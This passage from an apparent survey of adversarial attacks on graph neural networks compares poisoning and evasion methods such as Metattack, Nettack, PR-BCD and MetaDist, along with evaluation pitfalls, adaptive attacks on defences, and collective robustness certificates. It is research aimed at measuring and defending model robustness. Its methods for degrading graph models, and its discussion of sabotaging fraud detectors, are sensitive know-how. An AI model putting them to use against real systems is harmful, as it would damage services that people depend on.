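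On Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges made both the GCN and the column network less accurate than logistic regression on the papers' words, which ignores the citations. The citations added little accuracy on this dataset even before the attack. The column network misclassified 28.3% of papers on the clean graph and 32.2% after the self-training attack, so the citations had probably improved its accuracy by less than four percentage points. Where edges matter more, as in the earlier comparison on Cora, where they added 24 points, an attacker has to lower accuracy much further before a model that ignores the edges does better. With larger budgets, Metattack eventually pushed the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML below 50%.

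About 80% of Metattack's edits on Cora-ML were additions. Most additions joined papers in different classes, and most deletions separated papers in the same class. DICE follows this same rule, which 87% of Metattack's edits fitted, but DICE did far less damage. The edges Metattack selected also didn't stand out clearly by the degrees of their nodes or by how many shortest paths ran through them. Zügner and Günnemann leave open why these edges are so harmful.

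### Damaging embeddings without choosing a task

For DeepWalk, Bojchevski and Günnemann found a way to avoid the two-level problem. The matrix that DeepWalk approximately factorises has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much each of its independent patterns contributes. An embedding with K dimensions can keep at most K patterns, so the best possible embedding has the error

L = √(σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …), where k = K

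Suppose the singular values are 5, 3, 1 and 1, and K is 2. Then L is √2, or about 1.41. An edit that raises the third value to 2 increases L to about 2.24, while one that raises the first value from 5 to 8 does not change L. The general attack looks for edits that increase L, so that the embedding leaves out more of the graph's structure.

Recomputing the singular values for every possible edit would be slow, so the attack estimates them using eigenvalue perturbation theory. It starts from eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors u that satisfy Au = λDu, where D is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees. Flipping the edge between nodes i and j changes each eigenvalue by about

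Δλ = w(2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²))

where w is 1 for an addition and −1 for a deletion. Imagine a network with two communities and an eigenvector that has the value 0.1 for every node in one community and −0.1 in the other, with λ = 0.9. Adding an edge between the communities changes λ by −0.038, while adding one inside a community changes it by only 0.002. This takes almost no time to compute, and the new eigenvalues give upper bounds for the singular values.

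The method leaves out a logarithm in DeepWalk's matrix because no known formula handles it. In a test on 20,000 possible edits to Cora, its loss estimates still had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual loss, compared with 0.11 for a gradient-based version. The attacker scores each possible edit once and makes those with the highest scores.

This calculation doesn't use labels, test pairs or a task. To measure the damage, Bojchevski and Günnemann trained classifiers on the resulting embeddings. On PolBlogs, adding about 1,000 edges (6% of the total) lowered classification performance by more than 23%. On Citeseer, deleting 500 edges (13.6%) lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 5% to 11% for DeepWalk and four other methods, including a GCN. The GCN's results look noisy, since on Cora it lost 3.3% after 250 deletions but only 2.3% after 500.

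The targeted variants replace L with a loss for a particular node or set of pairs. To get one node misclassified, the attacker has to estimate its new embedding. This requires the changes in the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues, and takes minutes instead of seconds. The attacker then uses a classifier trained on the clean embeddings to calculate the node's margin after each possible edit. When the number of edits allowed was the node's degree plus three, all at the target itself, the attack caused 77.9% of the nodes in Cora to be misclassified, compared with 33.6% for random edits. The link prediction variant, described earlier, minimises average precision over known pairs.

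The general attack suits an attacker who doesn't know what the victim uses the embeddings for. But a higher L doesn't guarantee more harm to any particular task. Among the simple rules that Bojchevski and Günnemann tested for comparison, the one that raised L the most did not hurt classification the most.

### Edits wasted on nodes that are already wrong

Metattack's loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct or guessed class. Lowering p always helps in an attack on one node, but it can waste the budget in an attack on many. With two classes, lowering one node's p from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.69 but changes no prediction. Lowering another node's p from 0.6 to 0.45 raises the loss by only 0.29 but causes a new error.

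*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attack gets stuck on one node. Suppose deleting an edge lowers the node's p, the probability the model assigns to its correct class, from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves its former neighbour at 0.6. The attack should target the neighbour next. But the slope of cross-entropy has magnitude 1/p, so the first node gets a weight of 5 and the neighbour gets 1.67. The attack is likely to keep targeting the first node, which lowers its p and increases its weight further.

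In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found that evasion attacks using cross-entropy, with a budget of 1% of the edges on PubMed, used much of that budget on nodes that the model already misclassified. In some runs the loss kept rising while accuracy dropped at first and then recovered almost completely. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) tested a poisoning attack that used cross-entropy and found that changing 5% of the edges in Cora raised a retrained GCN's accuracy from 82.8% to 83.7%.

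Geisler and colleagues argue that a loss for attacking many nodes should give no reward for nodes that are already wrong, and should reward edits more the closer a correctly classified node is to the boundary. They compare several losses, which are easiest to write for two classes using the classification margin, m:

- Cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).
- The Carlini–Wagner loss, a common choice in attacks on image classifiers, is −m as long as the node is classified correctly and 0 after that.
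- Masked cross-entropy is cross-entropy averaged over the correctly classified nodes only.
- The tanh margin is tanh(−m), an S-shaped curve that is steep near m = 0 and flat far from it.

The model gets a node with a margin of −2 wrong, one with a margin of 0.2 barely right and one with a margin of 3 safely right. For these three nodes, the table shows how fast each loss rises as the margin falls. A gradient-based attack uses these rates to choose its edits. The values for masked cross-entropy leave out the division by the number of nodes. The last row is the loss −p, which Liu and colleagues propose.

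| Loss | Already wrong (m = −2) | Barely right (m = 0.2) | Safely right (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Probability, −p | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Suppose the attacker has one edit left, which can lower any one of the three margins by 0.5. The edit changes a prediction only if it lowers the second node's margin. With cross-entropy, the attacker targets the first node, and no prediction changes. Carlini–Wagner doesn't separate the second node from the third, so the attacker might target the third, which also changes nothing. With any of the other three losses, the attacker targets the second node, and accuracy falls from two in three to one in three.

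Geisler and colleagues ran the same greedy attack on Cora-ML with each loss, using a budget of 5% of the edges. A GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 77.1% with cross-entropy, and about twice as far with the other two losses, to 71.3% with masked cross-entropy and 71.7% with the tanh margin. With a budget of 1%, accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points with cross-entropy and 3.2 with masked cross-entropy.

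Masked cross-entropy hardly helped in attacks by projected gradient descent, which adjust all edges a little at a time. Once a node is misclassified, the loss stops rewarding the edge changes that caused the error. Those changes then shrink each time the attack scales its edits back to fit the budget, until the model classifies the node correctly again. The tanh margin avoids this because it still gives a small reward for pushing a misclassified node further past the decision boundary. For budgets above about 25% of the edges, a loss that concentrates on the safest nodes may work better, since those nodes take the most edits to misclassify.

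Attacking the nodes closest to the decision boundary first is provably optimal if no edit affects more than one attacked node and the number of edits needed to change a node's prediction depends only on that node's margin. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real graph, where a single edge can change many predictions.

Geisler and colleagues also made these attacks possible on much larger graphs. Their method, PR-BCD, evaluates only a random block of node pairs at a time, keeps the promising ones and replaces the rest with new random pairs. On a graph of 2.4 million products, whose full adjacency matrix would need 24 terabytes, changing about 2% of the edges, which is still more than a million edits, brought accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a neural network that ignores the graph.

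Liu and colleagues later applied the same idea to poisoning, replacing −ln p with −p in an attack that otherwise resembles Metattack. In tests by Peng and Xu with a 5% budget, a GCN's accuracy under this attack was 69.5% on Cora and 60.5% on Citeseer, compared with 75.2% and 68.3% under Metattack. On Cora-ML, accuracy under the two attacks differed by less than one percentage point.

*Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the usual loss but multiplies each node's contribution by a weight that falls exponentially as the margin grows, to direct most edits at nodes with small positive margins. Negative margins need separate treatment, because a weight that only falls as the margin grows would be largest for the most clearly misclassified nodes. The paper rejects the simpler plan of attacking nodes one at a time in order of margin, because it takes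 a lot of computation and ignores how each edge affects other nodes.

### MetaDist

The strongest attack in Peng and Xu's comparison is their own, MetaDist. It addresses two weaknesses in how Metattack uses guessed labels. Metattack treats each guess as certain, even if the surrogate gave it a probability of only 55%, and it doesn't update the guesses as the graph changes.

MetaDist uses two surrogates, a teacher trained on the clean graph and a student trained on the current altered graph. If the teacher gives class c the probability p_c and the student gives it q_c, the attack maximises

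Σ q_c ln(q_c/p_c), summed over the classes and averaged over the unlabelled nodes

The attack maximises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions, which is zero when the two models agree. After each edit, the teacher takes one small training step using the student's gradient and makes new predictions on the altered graph. Fully retraining the teacher would make it identical to the student, leaving the attack nothing to maximise.

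These are the accuracies after retraining, with 5% of the edges changed:

| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN, Metattack | GCN, Liu and colleagues | GCN, MetaDist | GAT, no attack | GAT, MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.8% | 75.2% | 69.5% | 67.2% | 84.4% | 78.6% |
| Citeseer | 72.1% | 68.3% | 60.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| PolBlogs | 95.2% | 77.6% | 74.4% | 68.1% | 95.4% | 75.6% |
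| Cora-ML | 85.6% | 80.6% | 79.9% | 73.8% | 85.6% | 76.8% |

GAT is the graph attention network. The surrogates were GCNs, so the GAT columns show how well the attack transfers to another type of model. Peng and Xu call the attack's transferability excellent, but on Cora the GAT lost 5.8 percentage points while the GCN lost 15.5. On PolBlogs and Cora-ML, most of the damage transferred.

The choice of divergence mattered more than updating the teacher. Accuracy on Citeseer fell only to 67.4% with the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which swaps p and q, but fell to 61.5% with a fixed teacher.

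Peng and Xu attribute some of the improvement over −p to larger gradients. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack always makes the highest-scoring flip, and multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change which flip that is. The relative sizes seem more important. With two classes and a teacher that gives one of them a probability of 99%, the gradient of the reverse divergence has a size of 0.43, 2.30 or 1.22 when the student gives that class a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. For −p, the sizes are 0.18, 0.50 and 0.18. Both losses give the most weight to uncertain nodes, but the reverse divergence also gives a fair amount to nodes that have recently become wrong. The resulting errors fit this explanation. Under the attack by Liu and colleagues, the model was mostly 40% to 70% confident in its wrong answers, while under MetaDist it was often close to 100% confident.

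### The same approach to link prediction

In their 2025 attack on link prediction, Li and colleagues apply meta-gradients to the variational graph autoencoder, the type of model that proved the most robust in the transfer tests by Sun and colleagues. The attacker trains a surrogate autoencoder, adds up the attack loss from every training step and differentiates the total with respect to A. The attacker then makes all the edits at once, choosing those with the largest gradients, whereas Metattack retrains after every edit. This needs much less computation, but it can't account for how some edits change the value of others.

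Li and colleagues tested their attack on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with budgets from 1% to 5% of the edges. They plot the drops in average precision and AUC without stating the numbers, and describe the attack as slightly better than six earlier ones. The attacker works against a chosen set of links, such as the test set, which is also a weakness of the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

The same paper also tests integrity attacks, which target a single link. Larger budgets did noticeably more damage across the whole test set but made little difference when the target was a single link. On Cora, the attack created a false link in all 20 attempts at every budget, and its success rate at hiding a real link rose only from 45% with a 1% budget to 50% with a 5% budget. Even a 1% budget is about 50 edits, which is already a lot for one pair of papers.

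These results also suggest that creating a link is easier than hiding one, at least for this model. On Citeseer and PubMed, the attack created links in 90% to 100% of attempts and hid them in 40% to 50%. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round and contradicts its own tables.)

### Who would want a model to fail

The motive for making a model less accurate about everyone is less obvious than a scammer's motive for causing one false recommendation. Bojchevski and Günnemann mention link farms and Sybil attacks, in which one person runs many fake identities, as typical ways to manipulate a network. But link farms exist to promote particular pages, so they are closer to integrity attacks.

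A competitor is a more plausible availability attacker. If a social network's recommendations become useless, some of its users may move to a rival. A saboteur might want a fraud detector to fail during the week of a larger crime.

People who want to resist surveillance might also prefer to attack overall accuracy. DICE, which researchers now use as a simple availability attack, comes from a 2018 paper, cited by Li and colleagues, on hiding individuals and communities in social networks. Members of a protest movement who know which of their connections are sensitive would do better to use an integrity attack that hides those connections. But if they don't know whom the police will look for, or if hiding only the sensitive connections would draw attention, making the whole analysis unreliable could protect more members. It would also cast false suspicion on people who have nothing to do with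 the movement.

All these attackers need more edits as the graph grows. A 5% budget on VK's network of 28 billion friendships would be 1.4 billion edits. A large bot operation might manage a small fraction of that, and a 1% budget hardly affected the citation networks in the Metattack experiments. Smaller systems, or a single region or product category within a large one, are more realistic targets.

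An availability attack also raises the error rate that operators normally measure. On Cora-ML, Metattack raised it by about eight percentage points with a 5% budget. An operator who tests the model on 200 labelled nodes would normally see random variation of about five points in either direction, so a rise of eight would stand out. With 50 labelled nodes, the variation is about ten points, and the operator could easily miss the attack. An operator whose first training data already contained the attack would have no earlier error rate for comparison.

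Once operators notice a poisoning attack, retraining on the same graph won't help, because it repeats the poisoning, but restoring the old weights might. In Zügner and Günnemann's test with a quarter of the edges altered, weights from the clean graph still gave 83% accuracy, so the operator could have recovered almost all of the lost accuracy without finding the altered edges. This wouldn't work against evasion attacks like those of Geisler and colleagues, which cause errors even though the model's weights are sound. The operator would instead have to restore an older copy of the graph or switch to a model that doesn't use the graph.

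Whether detection defeats an attack depends on the attacker's goal. The saboteur needs the fraud detector to fail for only a week and may finish before anyone restores the old model. The competitor and the protesters need the failure to last, or to be embarrassing enough that people still distrust the system after its operators repair it.

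## How attacks and defences are measured

An operator can spot an availability attack by watching the overall error rate, but an integrity attack may barely change that rate, so testers need different measures for the two. They must also decide how many targets share one edited graph, how many edits the attacker can make per target, and whether the attacker knows about the defence. These choices can change which attack looks strongest and which defence looks safest.

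### Measures for each goal

The basic measure of an integrity attack is its success rate, the share of targets whose predictions changed as the attacker wanted. Testers usually pick targets that the model classifies correctly before the attack, so that existing errors don't count as successes. The success rate doesn't measure how close failed attacks came, so it helps to report the classification margin too. If three edits lower a target's margin from 2.0 to 0.1, the attack has failed, but a fourth edit would probably succeed. For recommendations and search results, the useful measure is the change in rank together with the starting rank, since users see only the top few places.

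For an availability attack, the tester measures the drop in accuracy or average precision (AP) on a test set, preferably one that the attacker didn't have while choosing the edits.

An integrity test should also count how many predictions changed on nodes the attack did not target. Accuracy can miss these changes, because if 30 predictions become wrong and 30 become right, it stays the same although 60 have changed. After a poisoning attack, some of the changes come from retraining alone. The tester can measure this by training twice on the clean graph from different random weights. If the predictions of those two models differ on 3% of nodes, and a model trained on the edited graph differs from a clean one on 4%, the attack probably accounts for only about one percentage point.

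A global score can hide a complete integrity success. In the earlier example of a perfect ranking with 1,000 true and 1,000 false links, the scammer lowered AP only slightly by moving the false link between his account and the retired teacher's to the top. The exact figure follows from the ranks. Every true link drops by one place, so the k-th true link is now at rank k + 1, where the precision is k/(k + 1). The average over all the true links is

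AP = (1/1000) Σ k/(k + 1) = 1 − (H₁₀₀₁ − 1)/1000, where H₁₀₀₁ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1001 ≈ 7.486

This comes to 0.9935, a fall of 0.0065. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, LINE's AP on Cora varied twice as much under random additions.

Hiding a link is even harder to see. If an attacker pushes one true link from the top of the same list to the very bottom, the other 999 keep a precision of 1 and the hidden one has a precision of 1,000/2,000. AP is then 0.9995. Both effects shrink as the test set grows:

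| True links (and as many false ones) | AP after one false link moves to the top | AP after one true link moves to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.950 |
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.9935 | 0.9995 |
| 10,000 | 0.9991 | 0.99995 |

A larger test set makes AP a more precise measure of availability, but makes a single successful integrity attack harder to notice. The calculation may also overstate the operator's chance of noticing the attack, because it assumes that the attacked pair is in the test set.

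### A new graph for each target, or one graph for all

Jin and colleagues write the two goals as one formula, in which the attacker minimises a loss summed over a set of target nodes:

Σ ℓ(f(Ĝ)ᵤ, yᵤ), summed over the nodes u in the target set

Here f(Ĝ)ᵤ is the model's prediction for node u on the edited graph Ĝ, and yᵤ is the node's class. The set contains a few nodes in a targeted attack and all nodes in an untargeted attack. Either attack must use the same edited graph for every node in the set.

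Most integrity tests attack each target separately. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, the program restores the original graph after each target, so fifty targets produce fifty edited graphs, and the success rate is an average over all of them. This is a sensible way to study a scammer who targets one person. But an availability attacker has to do all the damage with a single edited graph, and an average over separate graphs doesn't estimate that damage.

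Testing attacks one at a time can overstate the damage they would do together on a single graph, partly because attacks can interfere with each other. Suppose paper b is linked to a neuroscience paper, a, and a biochemistry paper, d. Linking b to another biochemistry paper makes the model misclassify a, and linking b to another neuroscience paper makes it misclassify d. A tester who restores the graph between attacks records two successes out of two. On a single graph, either edit alone causes one error, but making both may cause none, because the words from the two newly linked papers partly cancel out at b. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, describe this problem in general terms. An attacker may need to insert certain edges to mislead some nodes but leave them out to mislead others, and so has to choose between the two groups.

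Even with one edit per target, an attack on many targets can require changing a large share of a graph's links. Ngo and colleagues report that one edit per target made a retrained GCN misclassify about a third of the targets on Cora. Targeting all 2,708 papers in Cora this way would take at least 1,354 edits, even if each edit served two papers, which is 27% of the links in their version of the dataset.

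On Citeseer, Nettack left a GCN correct on only 2% of the targets when it used a separate graph for each one. When it used one shared graph, with a budget of 5% of the edges, it raised the GCN's error rate by only 3.4 percentage points. The shared budget amounts to 0.09 edits per paper in the dataset, while the separate attacks had at least three edits for every target with a link.

If each separate attack had the whole budget and found the best possible edits, the number of successes would be an upper limit on the errors any single graph could cause. Published tests don't meet these conditions, since each target gets only a few edits and the algorithms don't search all the possibilities. The average can also be too low, because a poisoning edit may cause errors at nodes that nobody was targeting, and a test that checks only the target misses them.

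### How the test changes the ranking

The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026 covers up to 453,461 training runs, seven attacks and six graphs, with eight defences according to the abstract and nine according to the main text. All the attacks are integrity attacks on node classification, with budgets of one to five edits. Ngo and colleagues wanted to find out how much published rankings depend on the test conditions, and found that the rankings depend on them strongly.

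Most earlier studies chose targets using Nettack's method, which considers margins but not degree, the number of links a node has. Ngo and colleagues added the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. On citation networks, the attacks made undefended models misclassify only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most links. Nodes with few links or low margins were much more vulnerable. Ngo and colleagues conclude that tests that don't account for degree overstate how powerful the attacks are and how fragile the models are.

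That conclusion depends on the budget rule. Five edits are a large change for a paper with two links but a small one for a paper with 100. Under Nettack's original rule, where the budget grows with degree, well-connected nodes were almost as easy to attack as others. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, also set budgets in proportion to degree, and found that the number of edits needed to change a node's prediction usually grows in proportion to its number of links. The two sets of results agree, but they measure different things. The fixed budget is more realistic for a fraudster with a handful of fake accounts, who doesn't gain more accounts by choosing a more popular target.

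In the same study, degree mattered less for attacks on the whole test set, which tended to cause errors about equally often at nodes of every degree. Extra protection for marketplace accounts with few links may therefore help more against integrity attacks than against availability attacks.

Which attack performs best also depends on the edit budget. In tests with one edit per target on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, PR-BCD had the highest misclassification rate in 4 of 12 combinations of graph and trained model, more than any other attack. With two to five edits, Nettack had the highest rate in 36 of 48 combinations of graph, model and budget. PR-BCD did best against GCNs, the same type of model as its surrogate, and lost its advantage against models that differed more.

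The type of graph mattered even more. In citation networks, linked papers usually belong to the same class, while in the Chameleon and Squirrel graphs, linked nodes often belong to different classes. The table shows average ranks among the seven attacks, where 1 is the strongest. FGA flips the edge with the steepest gradient. L¹D-RND, a deliberately naive attack by Ngo and colleagues, picks nodes by their degree and features and edits their edges without using gradients or a surrogate model.

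| Attack | Citation networks | Chameleon and Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| L¹D-RND | 6.27 | 2.33 |

On Squirrel, one edit by Nettack made a fixed GCN misclassify 1.9% of the targets, while one edit by PR-BCD made it misclassify 69.9%. A company whose network resembles Squirrel would learn very little from a test on Cora. Results for these graphs also vary widely between runs. The naive attack on Squirrel had a mean of 24.9% and a standard deviation of 33.1 percentage points.

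Whether the victim model is tuned also affects the results. In practice, engineers try several settings and keep the model that does best on validation data, but many attack studies use one fixed configuration. When Ngo and colleagues tuned the victims, the models for Cora and Citeseer generally became more vulnerable, while some models for PubMed became more robust. For one combination of attack and model, the misclassification rate differed by 15.27% on average between the tuned and fixed versions. Since both versions are reasonable choices, a difference of a few points between two attacks on an untuned victim is weak evidence that one attack is stronger.

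Among the defences, GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, had the best results on the citation networks. With one edit per target, the fixed models misclassified an average of 5.0% of targets and the retrained ones 5.9%. On Chameleon, GNNGuard had no misclassified targets under any attack, but it achieved this by deleting every edge in the graph. Edge edits then couldn't affect the model, but the model also couldn't learn from the genuine links. The attack success rate doesn't reflect this loss, because the program selects its targets from the nodes that the defended model already classifies correctly. If a defence ruins accuracy on the clean graph, the program just has fewer nodes to choose from. Any report of a low success rate should therefore include the clean accuracy.

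The naive attack did surprisingly well against defended models on the citation networks. It had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Ngo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the progress claimed for more complex attacks. Another explanation is that the complex attacks had optimised their edits against undefended surrogates, and the defences then removed the effect of those edits. This would weaken the naive attack less because its edits are cruder.

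Many of the attacks can't handle large graphs. On a network of 169,343 arXiv papers, only three of the seven finished within the 120-hour limit. The strongest of these was SGA, which searches only a small part of the graph around the target. It made a fixed GCN misclassify 36.7% of targets with one edit and 58.7% with five.

### Nettack and Metattack on the same task

Few studies run an integrity attack and an availability attack on the same task and measure both with the same score. Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025) did so in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*. Their task was community detection, which means dividing a network into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. They used artificial networks of 1,000 nodes with known groups. In one version, 10% of the links ran between groups, and in the other, 50% did.

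The score was element-centric similarity, which compares two divisions of the network by looking at which nodes are grouped with each node. It is 1 if the divisions are identical. The table shows how far Nettack and Metattack lowered this score for four of the six models. DiffPool and DMoN find groups without using labels.

| Model | Nettack, 10% between groups | Metattack, 10% | Nettack, 50% | Metattack, 50% |
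|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Graph attention network | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| DiffPool | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| DMoN | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

In seven of these eight comparisons, the integrity attack (Nettack) lowered the overall score more than the availability attack (Metattack). The comparison is probably unfair, because only Metattack was designed to lower overall performance. Nettack presumably attacked many nodes, since an attack on one node in 1,000 could hardly lower the score by 0.27. Goel and colleagues list only "default settings" for both attacks, so the two may not have had equal budgets.

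The starting scores also seem to differ. In the networks with 50% of links between groups, the GCN scored 0.28 after either attack, a drop of 0.21 for Nettack and 0.11 for Metattack. Adding the drops back gives starting scores of 0.49 and 0.39, although the model and the type of network are the same, and this gap accounts for the whole difference between the two drops.

Even with equal budgets, the score would measure only one of the two goals, because it shows how well the model recovers the groups overall but not whether Nettack moved a particular node into another group. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same graph and the same number of edits, then report the overall score and the share of Nettack's targets that changed groups.

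### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

A defence might delete edges between nodes with dissimilar features. If a tester runs Nettack against an undefended model and applies the same edits to the defended one, the defence removes many of them and looks strong. An adaptive attacker, who knows the rule, would instead add edges between nodes with similar features.

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and found that almost none had been through such a test. They picked seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments:

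| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph while training the model |
| GRAND | Hides random features during training and rewards consistent predictions |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, or drops them |
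| RGCN | Describes nodes by probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Combines neighbours by an approximate median instead of an average |

They tested all seven on Cora-ML and Citeseer under both goals, with both evasion and poisoning. For the integrity goal, they attacked 120 nodes per data split, chosen to cover a range of degrees, with budgets of up to 200% of each target's degree, and measured the share of targets that were still classified correctly. For the availability goal, they allowed edits to up to 15% of the edges and measured accuracy on the test set.

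Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted their attack to each defence. They broke Jaccard-GCN with a first version in about half an hour, but SVD-GCN took three days because the step that keeps only the strongest patterns produces unstable gradients. For the search only, they replaced that step with weights that estimate how much of each new edge would survive it, so the attack used its budget on edges that get through. Against ProGNN, their edits at first worked only if the defender trained with the same random numbers as the attacker, so they optimised the edits against several stand-in models, each trained with different random numbers. They made every final measurement against the complete defence.

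Mujkanovic and colleagues also developed Meta-PGD for poisoning attacks on the whole test set. Metattack differentiates through training but makes one edit at a time and can't undo an early mistake. Meta-PGD uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the probabilities of all possible edits together. After each step, it scales the probabilities back so that the expected number of edits stays within the budget. Finally, it samples several graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most harmful one that is within the budget. They found that Meta-PGD was often stronger than Metattack.

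Defences can be compared without picking a single budget by plotting accuracy against budget, using the strongest attack found at each point, and measuring the area under the curve. For availability attacks, only the area above the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the graph counts, since an operator whose defence falls below that line would do better to use that network instead. This also gives no credit to a defence that is robust only because it ignores the edges. Suppose the network reaches 60%. Defence A's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% on the clean graph to 60% at a budget of 10% of the edges, while defence B's falls in a straight line from 84% to 60% at a budget of 5%. The areas are ½ × 20 × 10 = 100 for A and ½ × 24 × 5 = 60 for B, so A is more robust by this measure despite its lower accuracy on the clean graph.

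The areas were 40% smaller on average under adaptive attacks than under the usual ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN that Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned as carefully as the defences, and most of the others were about equal to it. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the edges. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings, though less than their inventors had reported. The best defence also depended on the graph, and GRAND looked much better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

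These results held for both goals, so the older tests failed because their attacks were too weak, not merely because they measured the wrong goal. The new attacks may also be too weak, since a failed attack doesn't prove that no stronger one exists.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their edited graphs as a quick first check for new defences. A defence that fails on any of these graphs isn't robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had contained only graphs made for the other defences. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the graph that harmed a model most was the one designed for it.

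### Does a defence from 2026 meet this standard?

ProGAP, a 2026 defence by Xue and colleagues, detects and deletes suspicious edges. They first train its detector on one large graph, such as a network of products, by adding edges with a standard attack and teaching the detector to recognise them. To use it on another graph, they leave the detector unchanged and learn prompts, which here are small vectors added to the features of nodes that seem vulnerable, mainly those that have few links or differ from their neighbours.

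In tests with 25% or 50% of the edges changed, ProGAP had the best accuracy in 22 of 28 settings. On Cora, with 50% of the edges changed by Metattack, one version of ProGAP reached 77.3% accuracy, while GNNGuard reached 35.7%. But the attacks in these tests were not designed for ProGAP.

Unlike most of the older studies, Xue and colleagues also report a test meant to represent an adaptive attacker. In this test, ProGAP's accuracy on Cora was 71.5% under evasion and 72.1% under poisoning, compared with about 59% and 60% for an undefended GCN. Several things make these figures hard to interpret:

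- The paper gives no budget for this test.
- It describes the attacks as "targeting classical defenses", which leaves open whether the attacker optimised any edits against ProGAP itself. If not, the test was closer to the quick first check than to an adaptive attack.
- It doesn't explain how the attack handled the step that deletes suspicious edges. This step has no useful gradient, and it is the sort of component that Mujkanovic and colleagues had to replace during their search.
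- On PubMed, the undefended GCN still reached 82.4% under the attack. ProGAP's 84.0% on the same graph is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

An attacker who knew how ProGAP works would have at least two obvious strategies. One is to add edges between nodes with similar features, since similarity is half of what the detector measures. The other is to delete edges, because ProGAP can remove added edges but can't restore deleted ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues found deletions especially effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. ProGAP might survive both strategies, but it doesn't meet the standard set in 2023 until someone tests it against them.

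Xue and colleagues also tested only attacks on overall accuracy. The prompts are meant to protect nodes with few links, which are the easiest targets for integrity attacks, but the experiments don't measure how often an attacker could change the prediction for one of those nodes.

### Certificates for one prediction and for many

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, whereas a certificate can establish that the model is robust within stated limits. A single-prediction certificate guarantees that no permitted edits within a given budget can change the model's prediction for a chosen node. This guarantee covers the integrity goal, but the certified prediction may still be wrong.

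The simplest way to extend such certificates to an availability attack is to check every node separately and count the guarantees. Schuchardt and colleagues explain why this count is too pessimistic. It allows the attacker to use a different edited graph against each node, as in the integrity tests described above, when in fact all the predictions come from the same graph. Their collective certificate instead asks how many predictions must survive under the worst single graph. The two counts are

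- one node at a time: Σ min 1[prediction for n unchanged]
- collective: min Σ 1[prediction for n unchanged]

where the sum runs over the nodes n, the minimum runs over all permitted graphs, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. In the first formula, each node has its own worst graph. In the second, one graph has to be the worst for all of them together, so the count can never be lower.

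Suppose the predictions for 100 nodes depend on separate neighbourhoods, and each prediction is certified against two changed features but not against three. An attacker may change 12 features in total. If the nodes are checked one at a time, none gets a guarantee, because the attacker could make all 12 changes in any one neighbourhood. But altering a prediction takes at least three changes in that node's neighbourhood, so the attacker can alter at most four predictions, and at least 96 will stay the same.

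Computing the exact minimum is usually infeasible. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore take existing certificates for single nodes and solve a linear program that distributes the attacker's budget over the graph, counting for each node only the edits that can reach it. They can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls and let the attacker choose which ones. On Citeseer, this raised the average number of feature changes the certificate could cover from 7 to 351.

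The gain depends on edits having local effects. If all 100 nodes in the example shared a neighbour, three changes to that neighbour's features might break every one of them, and the collective certificate would guarantee nothing. Added edges can also make effects less local by bringing distant parts of the graph within reach of a node, and the certificate has to count everything the permitted edits could bring within reach. If an attacker can add edges anywhere, that is probably most of the graph, so the figure of 351 for features isn't a reliable guide to added edges.

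A collective certificate also doesn't guarantee any particular prediction. In the example, it guarantees that 96 of the 100 predictions will survive but not which 96, so an integrity attacker could still choose any node and succeed. An operator worried about the accuracy of the whole system needs a collective certificate, but protecting the retired teacher requires a certificate for the predictions about her.

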